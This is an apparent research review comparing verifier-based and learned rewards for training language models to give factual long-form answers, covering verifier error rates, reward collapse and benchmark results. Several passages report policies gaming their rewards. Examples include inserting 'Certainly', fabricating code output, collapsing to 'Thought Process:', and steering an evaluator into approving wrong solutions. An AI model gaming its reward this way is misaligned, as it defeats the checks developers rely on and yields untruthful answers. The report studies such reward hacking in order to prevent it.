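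Collapse is therefore well established for mathematics and likely for science questions, but whether it occurs with long factual answers is still an open question. Self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail in He and colleagues' experiments, so 400 steps may be too few to show collapse. The P(True) result resembles the effect of KLCF's truthfulness reward, which suggests that answers may lose detail before outright collapse.

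Majority voting can also reward a wrong answer over abstaining. If a model gives the same wrong date in five of eight answers and abstains in three, the wrong date gets a reward of 1 and abstaining gets 0. Training then removes the abstentions, even though they are the better response.

### Ways to keep the reward accurate

Limiting drift is the easiest remedy, because most training methods already include a penalty for it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not increase the true reward at a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In He and colleagues' experiments with label-free rewards, tuning the penalty changed when the collapse happened but did not prevent it.

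*Survive or Collapse* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that the drift penalty can also fail when the reward has extremely large errors on a few answers. The policy can then gain a lot of reward by making those answers slightly more likely, with very little drift. This is less of a danger for truthfulness scores between 0 and 1, because no single error can exceed 1. KLCF's main runs had no drift penalty. They used a general quality reward to keep answers readable, and the measured divergence from the base model stayed at about 0.005.

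To stop training at the right time, developers need a measure other than the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on its own judgements of its solutions. Late in training, the policy learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions, so accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Stopping when accuracy peaked on a validation set avoided the collapse, but it did not make the evaluator any harder to exploit.

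A validation set needs correct answers or an external verifier, but it doesn't need many checks. Verifying 500 independently chosen claims is enough to estimate a precision of around 60% to within about 4 percentage points. Developers should also measure recall, because on precision alone they would have chosen the KLCF policy that lost almost half its recall on LongWiki.

Using a few labels during training may help more than stopping early. In the same meta-evaluation study, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that mixing labelled and unlabelled questions made training steadier. Training with label-free rewards reached 33% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 30% for training on the smaller labelled set, but it could collapse after its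 peak. Labels should be added before a collapse, because the policy may stop sampling the correct answer, and *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) points out that even a verifier cannot select it then.

The most direct way to keep a learned reward model accurate is to label some of the policy's new answers and retrain the model on them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. By KLCF's timings, using FActScore to check the answers from one step in 20 would add about 53 seconds per step on average, bringing a step to about 265 seconds before retraining time. That is less than a quarter of the time a step takes when FActScore checks every answer.

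The reward model should be trained on the old examples as well as the new ones. A conservative reward model learns to be cautious by training on unfamiliar claims, most of which are false. As the policy improves, it makes fewer such claims, so a reward model trained only on recent answers could become less cautious.

Developers can also search for weaknesses in the reward model before the policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. The experiments covered problems such as flattery and gaming of code tests, so the auditor's value against factual errors is unknown.

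Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, apply a similar idea to hallucinations. A detector and a generator start from the same model and take turns training:

1. The detector first learns from human-labelled examples to spot claims that a given document does not support.
2. The generator learns to write unsupported claims that the detector often misses. It earns more when fewer of the detector's ten attempts succeed, but nothing if all ten fail.
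3. The detector trains on the generator's new claims, mixed with faithful ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter detector reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.3 on the RAGTruth test, compared with 74.5 for GPT-4o with written reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested whether the changing generator mattered by running two rounds with a smaller model on another set of tests. The detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4 when the generator kept learning. When the generator was fixed, the same amount of training raised the score to 83.3 and then lowered it to 73.6. Continued training on old examples can therefore make a detector much worse.

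Without extra checks, the generator also learned to game its reward by writing faithful claims, which the detector rightly did not flag but which counted as missed hallucinations. None of ten sampled outputs was a real hallucination, compared with nine in ten when the checks were used. One of those checks uses reference answers, so the method still depends on some ground truth.

Self-play might supply a factuality reward model with harder examples, but this experiment does not test that use. Its detector checks claims against a supplied document, which a factuality reward model does not have. Its generator also learns to hallucinate, whereas a factuality policy is supposed to become more truthful. Developers adapting the method would need to know which of the generator's claims are factually false. They could create some false claims by altering verified facts, such as dates, but would still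 need an external verifier to cover a broader range of errors.

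## How close external verifiers come to the truth

Most remedies for an unreliable reward model use an external verifier to supply fresh labels or to help developers decide when to stop training, but verifiers make mistakes too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who trained a policy against VeriScore, state that no method can check the facts in a long answer consistently and precisely.

### One claim through the pipeline

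Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims by the search assistant PerplexityAI that FActScore's human annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that the annotators had been wrong about three of them. One of the three came from a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Arbore, in which PerplexityAI wrote that he had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this in its article on the newspaper, but not in its article on Arbore.

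An automated verifier could fail on this claim in several ways. The extractor might leave "he" in place of Arbore's name. Extraction also varies from run to run. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and fewer than half yielded identical lists of claims. VeriScore also extracted some bare song titles and near-copies of earlier claims, and counted them as supported.

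The search can also miss the right page. A verifier that reads only Arbore's own article would reject the claim, as the annotators did. Amatya and colleagues used the same judging model to check the same biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision for an untrained Llama 3.1 8B was 35% with the web and 14% with the article, and the change of source altered the ranking of the trained models. Even when a search finds the right page, its short snippet may leave out the relevant sentence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a newer verifier, FaStFact, that reads longer passages for this reason.

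The source itself may also be wrong. One of the 30 re-examined claims repeated an error in Wikipedia, which said in one place that the film *Kick* had won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director but listed only one in another. If a page is outdated, the verifier rejects the newer fact.

Given the right passage, the judging model still has to recognise that "The Românul staff came to include Zamfir Arbore" supports the claim. It may also accept claims that the passages don't support. Min and colleagues found that this accounted for most of ChatGPT's errors when it judged claims using retrieved passages.

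### Agreement with human annotators

For FActScore, two people labelled the same 10% of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's. For each model, the best automated version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the score based on human labels.

That figure describes a model's average score, which can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a method based on a small LLaMA model, but the LLaMA method came closer to the human average scores for text written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT because its wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancelled out. Its average for PerplexityAI was off by almost 10 points. Training compares a handful of answers to the same question, so errors have much less chance to cancel.

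SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced in 2024, extended claim checking beyond biographies. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites vague references, drops irrelevant facts and searches the web to check each remaining one. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time and was right in 76% of 100 sampled disagreements. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% and the annotators' at most 79%. Both figures are optimistic because SAFE and the annotators can agree on a wrong verdict.

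The most recent audit of VeriScore is less favourable. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, and VeriScore matched 84% of those shared verdicts. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much VeriScore understates factuality. The untrained Llama model made 27.6 claims per biography, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them. If the evidence supports 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones, about 17 claims per biography are supported. VeriScore would then reject about 32% of supported claims and accept about 3% of unsupported ones. The estimate rests on only 203 claims, all clear enough for both annotators to agree on.

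The audit also tests only how well VeriScore judges claims against search results. The annotators judged each claim only from search results, so they too marked a true claim as unsupported when the search failed to confirm it. VeriScore therefore probably rejects more than 32% of true claims.

Experts often disagree about whether a claim is true. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers about political news. Their agreement on whether the claims were true was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on what type of source an answer cited (0.83) and on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). Most disagreements about truth were over how strict to be, such as whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" hold some view of the UN Security Council.

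An AI judge with web access reached an average F1 score of 0.69 across true and false claims, measured against the experts' final labels. It often rejected claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were either correct or involved a real ambiguity. One disputed claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Some of the judge's apparent errors are therefore due to lenient human labels.

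### Wrong references and rejected paraphrases

Short answers avoid the problems of claim extraction, but the reference answer can be wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. They removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, then compared the reference answers to the remaining 1,218 questions with web sources. They removed 12% of these questions, 101 for ambiguity or conflicting sources and 44 because the sources did not agree with the reference number to within 5%. They also corrected some reference answers and kept the questions.

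The share of faulty questions in the original set may be lower, because in the earlier steps Haas and colleagues preferred questions that leading models had answered wrongly, and a wrong reference answer makes a question look hard. Developers who select difficult questions for training can also end up favouring questions with wrong references. Training then penalises the policy for giving the true answer and rewards it for repeating the mistake.

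Reference answers can also be too exact. Replacing single numbers with acceptable ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. For example, any longitude for Lilongwe from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct.

Haas and colleagues had a language model grade each answer ten times, then examined the answers with the most varied grades to see which kinds were hard to grade. Some were correct answers with extra information, and some were near misses, such as 180 stars per hour where the reference was 200. Others were vague refusals, which the grader sometimes treated as attempts to answer. If a grader makes that mistake during factuality training, a policy that abstains won't reliably receive the reward for abstaining.

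Rule-based graders are more consistent, but they reject many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In one, almost every mathematics answer that rule-based checkers accepted was correct, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Another study found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation.

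Language-model graders tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

### When the learning signal survives

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by two error rates. FN is the share of correct answers it rejects (false negatives), and FP is the share of wrong answers it accepts (false positives). If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

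J = 1 − FN − FP.

When J is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average, so training favours them. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers. With the rates estimated above for VeriScore, J is 1 − 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.65.

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, a verifier with any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one if the policy sometimes answers correctly, and a smaller J only makes training slower. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

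Real training runs end before a model that learns slowly catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the final score in these experiments was 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Moderate noise lowers scores less. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score during training on code was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where J is zero.

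J compares correct answers with wrong ones, but factuality training also compares both with abstaining. Suppose an accepted answer earns +1, a rejected one −1 and an abstention 0. The verifier accepts an answer that has probability p of being correct with probability FP + J·p. If J is positive, answering pays when this is above one half, or when

p > (0.5 − FP) / J.

| Verifier | FN | FP | J | Answer when p exceeds |
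|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equal error rates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| VeriScore, estimated from the audit | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Rejects half of correct answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accepts many wrong answers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A verifier that rejects half of all correct answers still has a J of 0.5, so it can train a policy to favor correct answers over wrong ones. But it never gives answering a higher expected reward than abstaining, even when the policy is certain. This may explain why the policy abstained on nearly every question in the TruthRL experiment with a rule-based verifier. A verifier that accepts too many wrong answers encourages guessing instead. Developers can correct for both problems by adjusting the reward for abstaining if they have measured the two error rates.

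### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The two-rate model treats errors as random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that real verifiers make persistent errors on particular tasks, and that studies with random noise do not capture these errors. A policy can learn to exploit them, as it can with a learned reward model, so the false-positive rate may rise during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added flaws to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracy for two of these flaws, compared with 85.6% for the unflawed checker.

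- When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy stopped using the format and eventually scored about as well as with the unflawed checker.
- When it accepted answers close to the right number, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50. With nearly all answers earning the same reward, learning stalled.
- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.
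- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

These results depended on how easily the policy could find the checker's flaw and whether exploiting it interfered with solving the problem. The checker's initial error rate did not predict them, since training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

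The arithmetic results suggest that a judge that accepts dates a few years off could train a policy to give approximate dates, while one that rejects an unusual date format would probably do little lasting harm. Policies do exploit flaws in language-model judges. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Most of the studies in their survey concern mathematics, so it is less clear how often policies exploit verifiers that check claims against documents.

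A verifier can also get worse because the policy gets better at writing plausible answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### What human checkers miss

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that people have the same difficulty. The researchers trained a model that answers questions about images, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Ten people then judged whether false sentences from the model's descriptions, 100 from before the training and 100 from after, matched their images. They caught 70% of the false sentences from before the training but only 60% of those from after.

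Training may have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. If so, people could miss a larger share of the remaining errors but fewer errors in total. A rise in the share missed from 30% to 40% is offset if training removes more than a quarter of all errors. On Pang and colleagues' own test questions, the error rate fell by about 42%, from 39.3% to 22.7%, though those questions differ from free descriptions.

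Another reward gave a larger penalty for mistakes on questions that people often get wrong. Five volunteers judged each item within 20 seconds, and their judgments determined the penalties. People caught 77.2% of the false sentences from the model trained with this reward. The model also answered slightly more test questions correctly than it did when trained with the ordinary reward.

The study concerns images, where checkers can see the evidence directly. To check a historical claim, they must first find the evidence, so they might miss more errors. If the verifier and the human checkers both miss an error, any audit of the verifier counts that as a success. An audit of the original model's answers may also overstate how well human checking will work after training.

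### When verifier errors match the policy's

A verifier's errors come largely from its sources and its judging model, while a reward based on the policy's self-knowledge tends to share the policy's errors.

Rewards based on majority voting can become less accurate during training. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers varied so much that they rarely matched a wrong majority. As training makes a policy more consistent, its wrong answers start to match each other, so more of them are rewarded. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

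An external verifier loses its advantage when the judge relies on its own memory. The verifier from Zheng and colleagues saves money by skipping the search when it is confident, as do FaStFact and FIRE, which *MAD-Fact* describes. Such a verifier never looks up a false claim that it is confident is true. If the judge also comes from the same base model as the policy, its verdict on that claim is no more independent than a self-knowledge reward.

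Even a verifier that always searches can share an error with the policy if both depend on the same source. Most language models learn from Wikipedia in pretraining, so when an article is wrong, the policy may repeat the mistake and a verifier that uses Wikipedia will confirm it. Checking against a second, independent source would catch some of these errors. Developers can measure how much a judge relies on memory by giving it altered documents that contradict well-known facts and counting how often its verdict follows the document.

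## Which approach has produced more factual models in direct comparison

Verifiers and learned reward models both make mistakes, so the most direct way to compare them is to train the same model with each and test the results. Li and colleagues did this by training some policies with KLCF, which checks claims only before training, and others with FActScore as the reward.

The two starting models were the base version of Qwen2.5-14B and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its R1 reasoning model. The table gives the FActScore on 500 biographies, and precision and recall on two tests of 250 questions each.

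| Training | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| + P(True) reward | 52.0% | 0.567 | 0.498 | 0.718 | 0.232 |
| + FActScore reward | 54.8% | 0.473 | 0.532 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| + KLCF | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 |
| Fine-tuned model | 48.7% | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.760 | 0.403 |
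| + FActScore reward | 57.6% | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.780 | 0.406 |
| + FActScore reward and claim count | 53.9% | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.757 | 0.652 |
| + KLCF | 55.7% | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.668 |

When training started from the base model, KLCF beat the FActScore reward on every measure in the table. The label-free P(True) reward gave slightly higher precision than KLCF on LongWiki and LongFact, but much lower recall.

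When training started from the fine-tuned model, the results were mixed. The FActScore reward led to a higher FActScore (57.6% against 55.7%) and higher precision on LongWiki (0.647 against 0.597), but KLCF had much higher recall. On LongWiki, KLCF's recall corresponds to roughly 21 supported claims per answer, against 15 for the FActScore reward.

Oddly, training the base model on FActScore led to a lower FActScore than KLCF did. This may be because a base model has not yet learned to write good answers, and KLCF also rewards general quality. The base model is also a weak starting point. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, had a FActScore of 61.1% without any factuality training, almost the same as the base model after KLCF. The KLCF policy gave far more detail than the Instruct model (LongFact recall of 0.776 compared with 0.412) but was less precise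 (0.704 compared with 0.788).

KLCF also improved the assistant model, raising its FActScore to 65.0% and its LongFact recall to 0.686. It raised FActScore from 36.6% to 55.0% for the 7B base model and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the 32B base model. Li and colleagues did not train any of these three models with a verifier reward, so the results show that KLCF works at several model sizes, but not that it works better than a verifier reward at those sizes.

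### How much of KLCF's advantage comes from rewarding recall

KLCF and the FActScore reward get their scores from different sources, and KLCF also rewards recall, while FActScore measures only precision. To separate the effects of these differences, Li and colleagues trained another policy from the fine-tuned model with a reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims. The table shows how much of the gap between the FActScore reward and KLCF this closed. The last two rows give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's.

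| Measure | FActScore reward | With claim count | KLCF | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki recall | 0.472 | 0.616 | 0.663 | 75% |
| LongFact recall | 0.406 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 94% |
| Factory recall | 0.143 | 0.213 | 0.221 | 90% |
| Preferred on LongFact | 29.6% | 70.3% | 79.3% | 82% |
| Preferred on Factory | 30.2% | 61.5% | 66.5% | 86% |

Most of KLCF's advantage in recall and in GPT-4.1's preferences therefore seems to come from rewarding detail, which a verifier-based reward can also do. On F1, the verifier with a claim count nearly matched KLCF on LongFact (0.685 against 0.692) and slightly exceeded it on Factory (0.247 against 0.242).

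Li and colleagues report a larger gap in F1 on LongWiki, 0.610 for the verifier with a claim count against 0.651 for KLCF, but both figures are doubtful. An answer's F1 can't be higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 over a whole test can't be higher than the average of the mean precision and mean recall. The precision and recall in the first table put that limit at 0.592 for the verifier and 0.630 for KLCF, and each reported F1 is above its limit. The averages may cover different sets of answers, or the paper's table may contain errors.

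KLCF still had a small lead when the verifier reward included a claim count, with precision 2 to 3 points higher and recall also higher on LongWiki, LongFact and Factory. The learned reward may give a better signal, but the lead could also come from tuning. Li and colleagues tried six sets of weights for KLCF's factual rewards on the same tests and chose the best, but they report only one version of the verifier reward with a claim count. The claim count also gives credit for any claim, while KLCF's checklist gives credit only for facts that passed a filter for importance.

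The best evidence that the learned reward itself helps comes from a smaller experiment with DPO. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and paired the best with the worst, once according to FActScore and once according to KLCF's factual rewards. They then trained the fine-tuned model on each set of 13,230 pairs. Training on KLCF's pairs gave a FActScore of 54.9%, compared with 53.0% for FActScore's own pairs. Precision on LongWiki was also higher (0.584 versus 0.538), while recall was nearly identical (0.505 versus 0.502).

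Extra detail can't explain this result, since recall hardly changed. One possible explanation is that choosing the highest and lowest of eight FActScores often selects answers that the verifier scored wrongly. KLCF combines several measures, so one mistake may have less influence on which answers it selects. However, the gains are small, and the results are reported without margins of error.

### Shared judges and shared evidence

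Qwen2.5-72B labelled KLCF's training claims and also judged the claims in all four tests, so the same errors can affect both training and test results. For the FActScore and Factory tests, it used the same copy of Wikipedia as for the labels.

The overlap probably exaggerates KLCF's improvement over untrained models more than its lead over the FActScore reward, because a policy trained on FActScore can also learn a verifier's mistakes. But KLCF may still have benefited more from the overlap. Li and colleagues' timings for the FActScore reward include an external search service, so the policy trained on that reward may have learned from different evidence than the Wikipedia copy used in the tests.

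Preference judgments from GPT-4.1, a separate judge, also favour KLCF. But these judgments seem to favour coverage over accuracy, so they are better evidence of fuller answers than of more accurate ones.

A fairer test would grade every policy with judges that had no part in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses this design to compare verifiers of different quality. Each policy trains with one verifier, and three frontier models from different companies then grade its answers. Averaging their grades makes the result depend less on any one judge's errors.

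### Training a model to leave out what it doubts

*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, compares two verifier rewards with a method that uses correctness labels only before training. The method, Calibration-Aware Generation, works as follows:

1. A reasoning model answers each question, writing out its reasoning first.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning against search results. The researchers mark the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
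3. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and softening or removing the rest.
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the reasoning, the reliability marks and the rewritten answer.

Smaller models also go through distillation, in which they write their own answers and learn to match a larger trained model's word-by-word predictions. The trained model needs no verifier when it answers a question, because it writes the reliability marks itself.

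The table shows averages over five sets of questions that call for long answers, all scored with VeriScore.

| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Qwen3-8B F1 | Llama 3.1 8B precision | Llama 3.1 8B recall | Llama 3.1 8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| RL with VeriScore | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RL with Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
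| Fine-tuning with reliability marks | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |
| The same, plus distillation | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 | – | – | – |

The new method had the highest precision and F1 on both models. Its advantage over the verifier rewards came from precision, since its recall was lower than theirs on Llama and lower than VeriScore's on Qwen.

This method trains the policy directly on the labels through imitation, without a reward, so it doesn't test a learned reward model. The result supports one part of the case for labelling once, that a single batch of checked claims can teach a model to tell which of its own statements are reliable. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on those labels would work well in reinforcement learning.

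In further tests on Qwen3-14B, both the rewritten answers and the reliability marks contributed to the improvement. Average F1 over the five sets was 67.5 before training and 73.1 with the full method. Training on the rewritten answers without the marks raised it to 69.7, slightly above the two verifier rewards (69.2 and 68.5). Training on the marks with the original answers raised it to only 68.0. GPT-5, which decided how to rewrite the answers, therefore contributed to the improvement, and it was also the judge in the tests.

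The verifier rewards also did much worse in this comparison than in earlier work. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In *Only Say What You Know*, the same model's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% after training with the same reward. The two papers used different judges and sources of evidence, but that probably doesn't explain why a 30-point gain disappeared. The later runs may have used less suitable settings or training questions. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the new method works than that it beats a well-tuned verifier reward.

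### An independent rerun of published methods

Researchers who propose a method usually also run the methods they compare it with, and may tune their own more carefully. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a comparison of five methods that other groups had developed, not including KLCF. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and ran the same tests on each model.

Two of the methods train on stored answers. FLAME uses DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision, and FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and Meta's VeriScore reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, use reinforcement learning with outside checks. The fifth method, FAITH, is the closest to a learned reward based on self-knowledge. It estimates whether the model knows each answer by measuring how much the model's repeated answers vary, adds that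 estimate to the prompt, and uses a trained reward model during reinforcement learning.

The biography figures below count only supported claims that are relevant to the question.

| Training | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1 | TruthfulQA answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 43.5% |
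| KnowRL | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 17.0% |

No method made the model substantially more factual. FactGRPO's gain in F1 was statistically significant but small. FAITH had the highest precision only because its answers were a few words long.

FAITH's failure is weak evidence about learned rewards, because the failure began before reinforcement learning. FAITH first fine-tunes the model on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO's loss on TruthfulQA also appeared in its supervised stage. In the methods with a separate supervised stage, later training changed accuracy on short questions by less than 1 percentage point. The rerun therefore mostly compares the supervised stages and provides little evidence about which reward is better.

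Amatya and colleagues also trained on a much smaller scale than the original work. For FactGRPO, they ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published gain from 25.9% to 47.1%. A longer run might have recovered more of that gain.

Models released by the original developers avoid this problem, and Amatya and colleagues tested two of them. FactAlign's model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its starting model and 6% more supported ones, so training on a verifier's labels did improve it. KnowRL's model went from nine correct answers to two on 500 SimpleQA questions, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 10% to 93%. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure leaves out declined questions. Comparisons that report only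 accuracy on attempted questions can therefore make a model look more factual even if it knows no more, or recalls less.

### Other comparisons and larger models

Outside checks led to higher precision than label-free confidence in the FactTune experiments, but *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite result for short questions. It compares a reward for giving similar answers to different wordings of the same question with a reward for matching a reference answer. Both models could read retrieved documents. A language-model judge marked 59.0% of answers correct with the similarity reward and 52.0% with the reference reward.

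The reference reward in this experiment was weak because it used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference, so a correct answer in different words could score badly. The model trained on it scored higher on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap (37.4 against 23.5), but fewer of its answers were correct. Agreement between answers can therefore be a better reward than word matching, but a verifier that recognises paraphrases might reverse this result.

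Two other experiments come close to comparing the approaches, but neither does so directly. Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with Gemma's own ratings but not with a search-based verifier used as a reward. The tests of Internal Coherence Maximization on TruthfulQA compared its labels with true labels as training data for a judge, not for a policy that states facts.

Evidence from larger models also covers only one approach at a time. Wei and colleagues found that TruthRL reduced hallucinations in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues repeated FLAME's training on Llama 2 70B, and the resulting model had a FActScore of 54.2% on biographies. Ordinary preference training lowered the score from 53.9% to 51.6%, so FLAME mainly avoided a loss. FLAME also made the model less helpful. Its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model's answers, compared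 with 51.2% in the original FLAME paper.

Companies have published research on both approaches, including Baidu's work on KLCF and Meta's on its VeriScore reward. Both papers describe experiments on openly available models, so they don't show which reward either company uses to train its commercial products.
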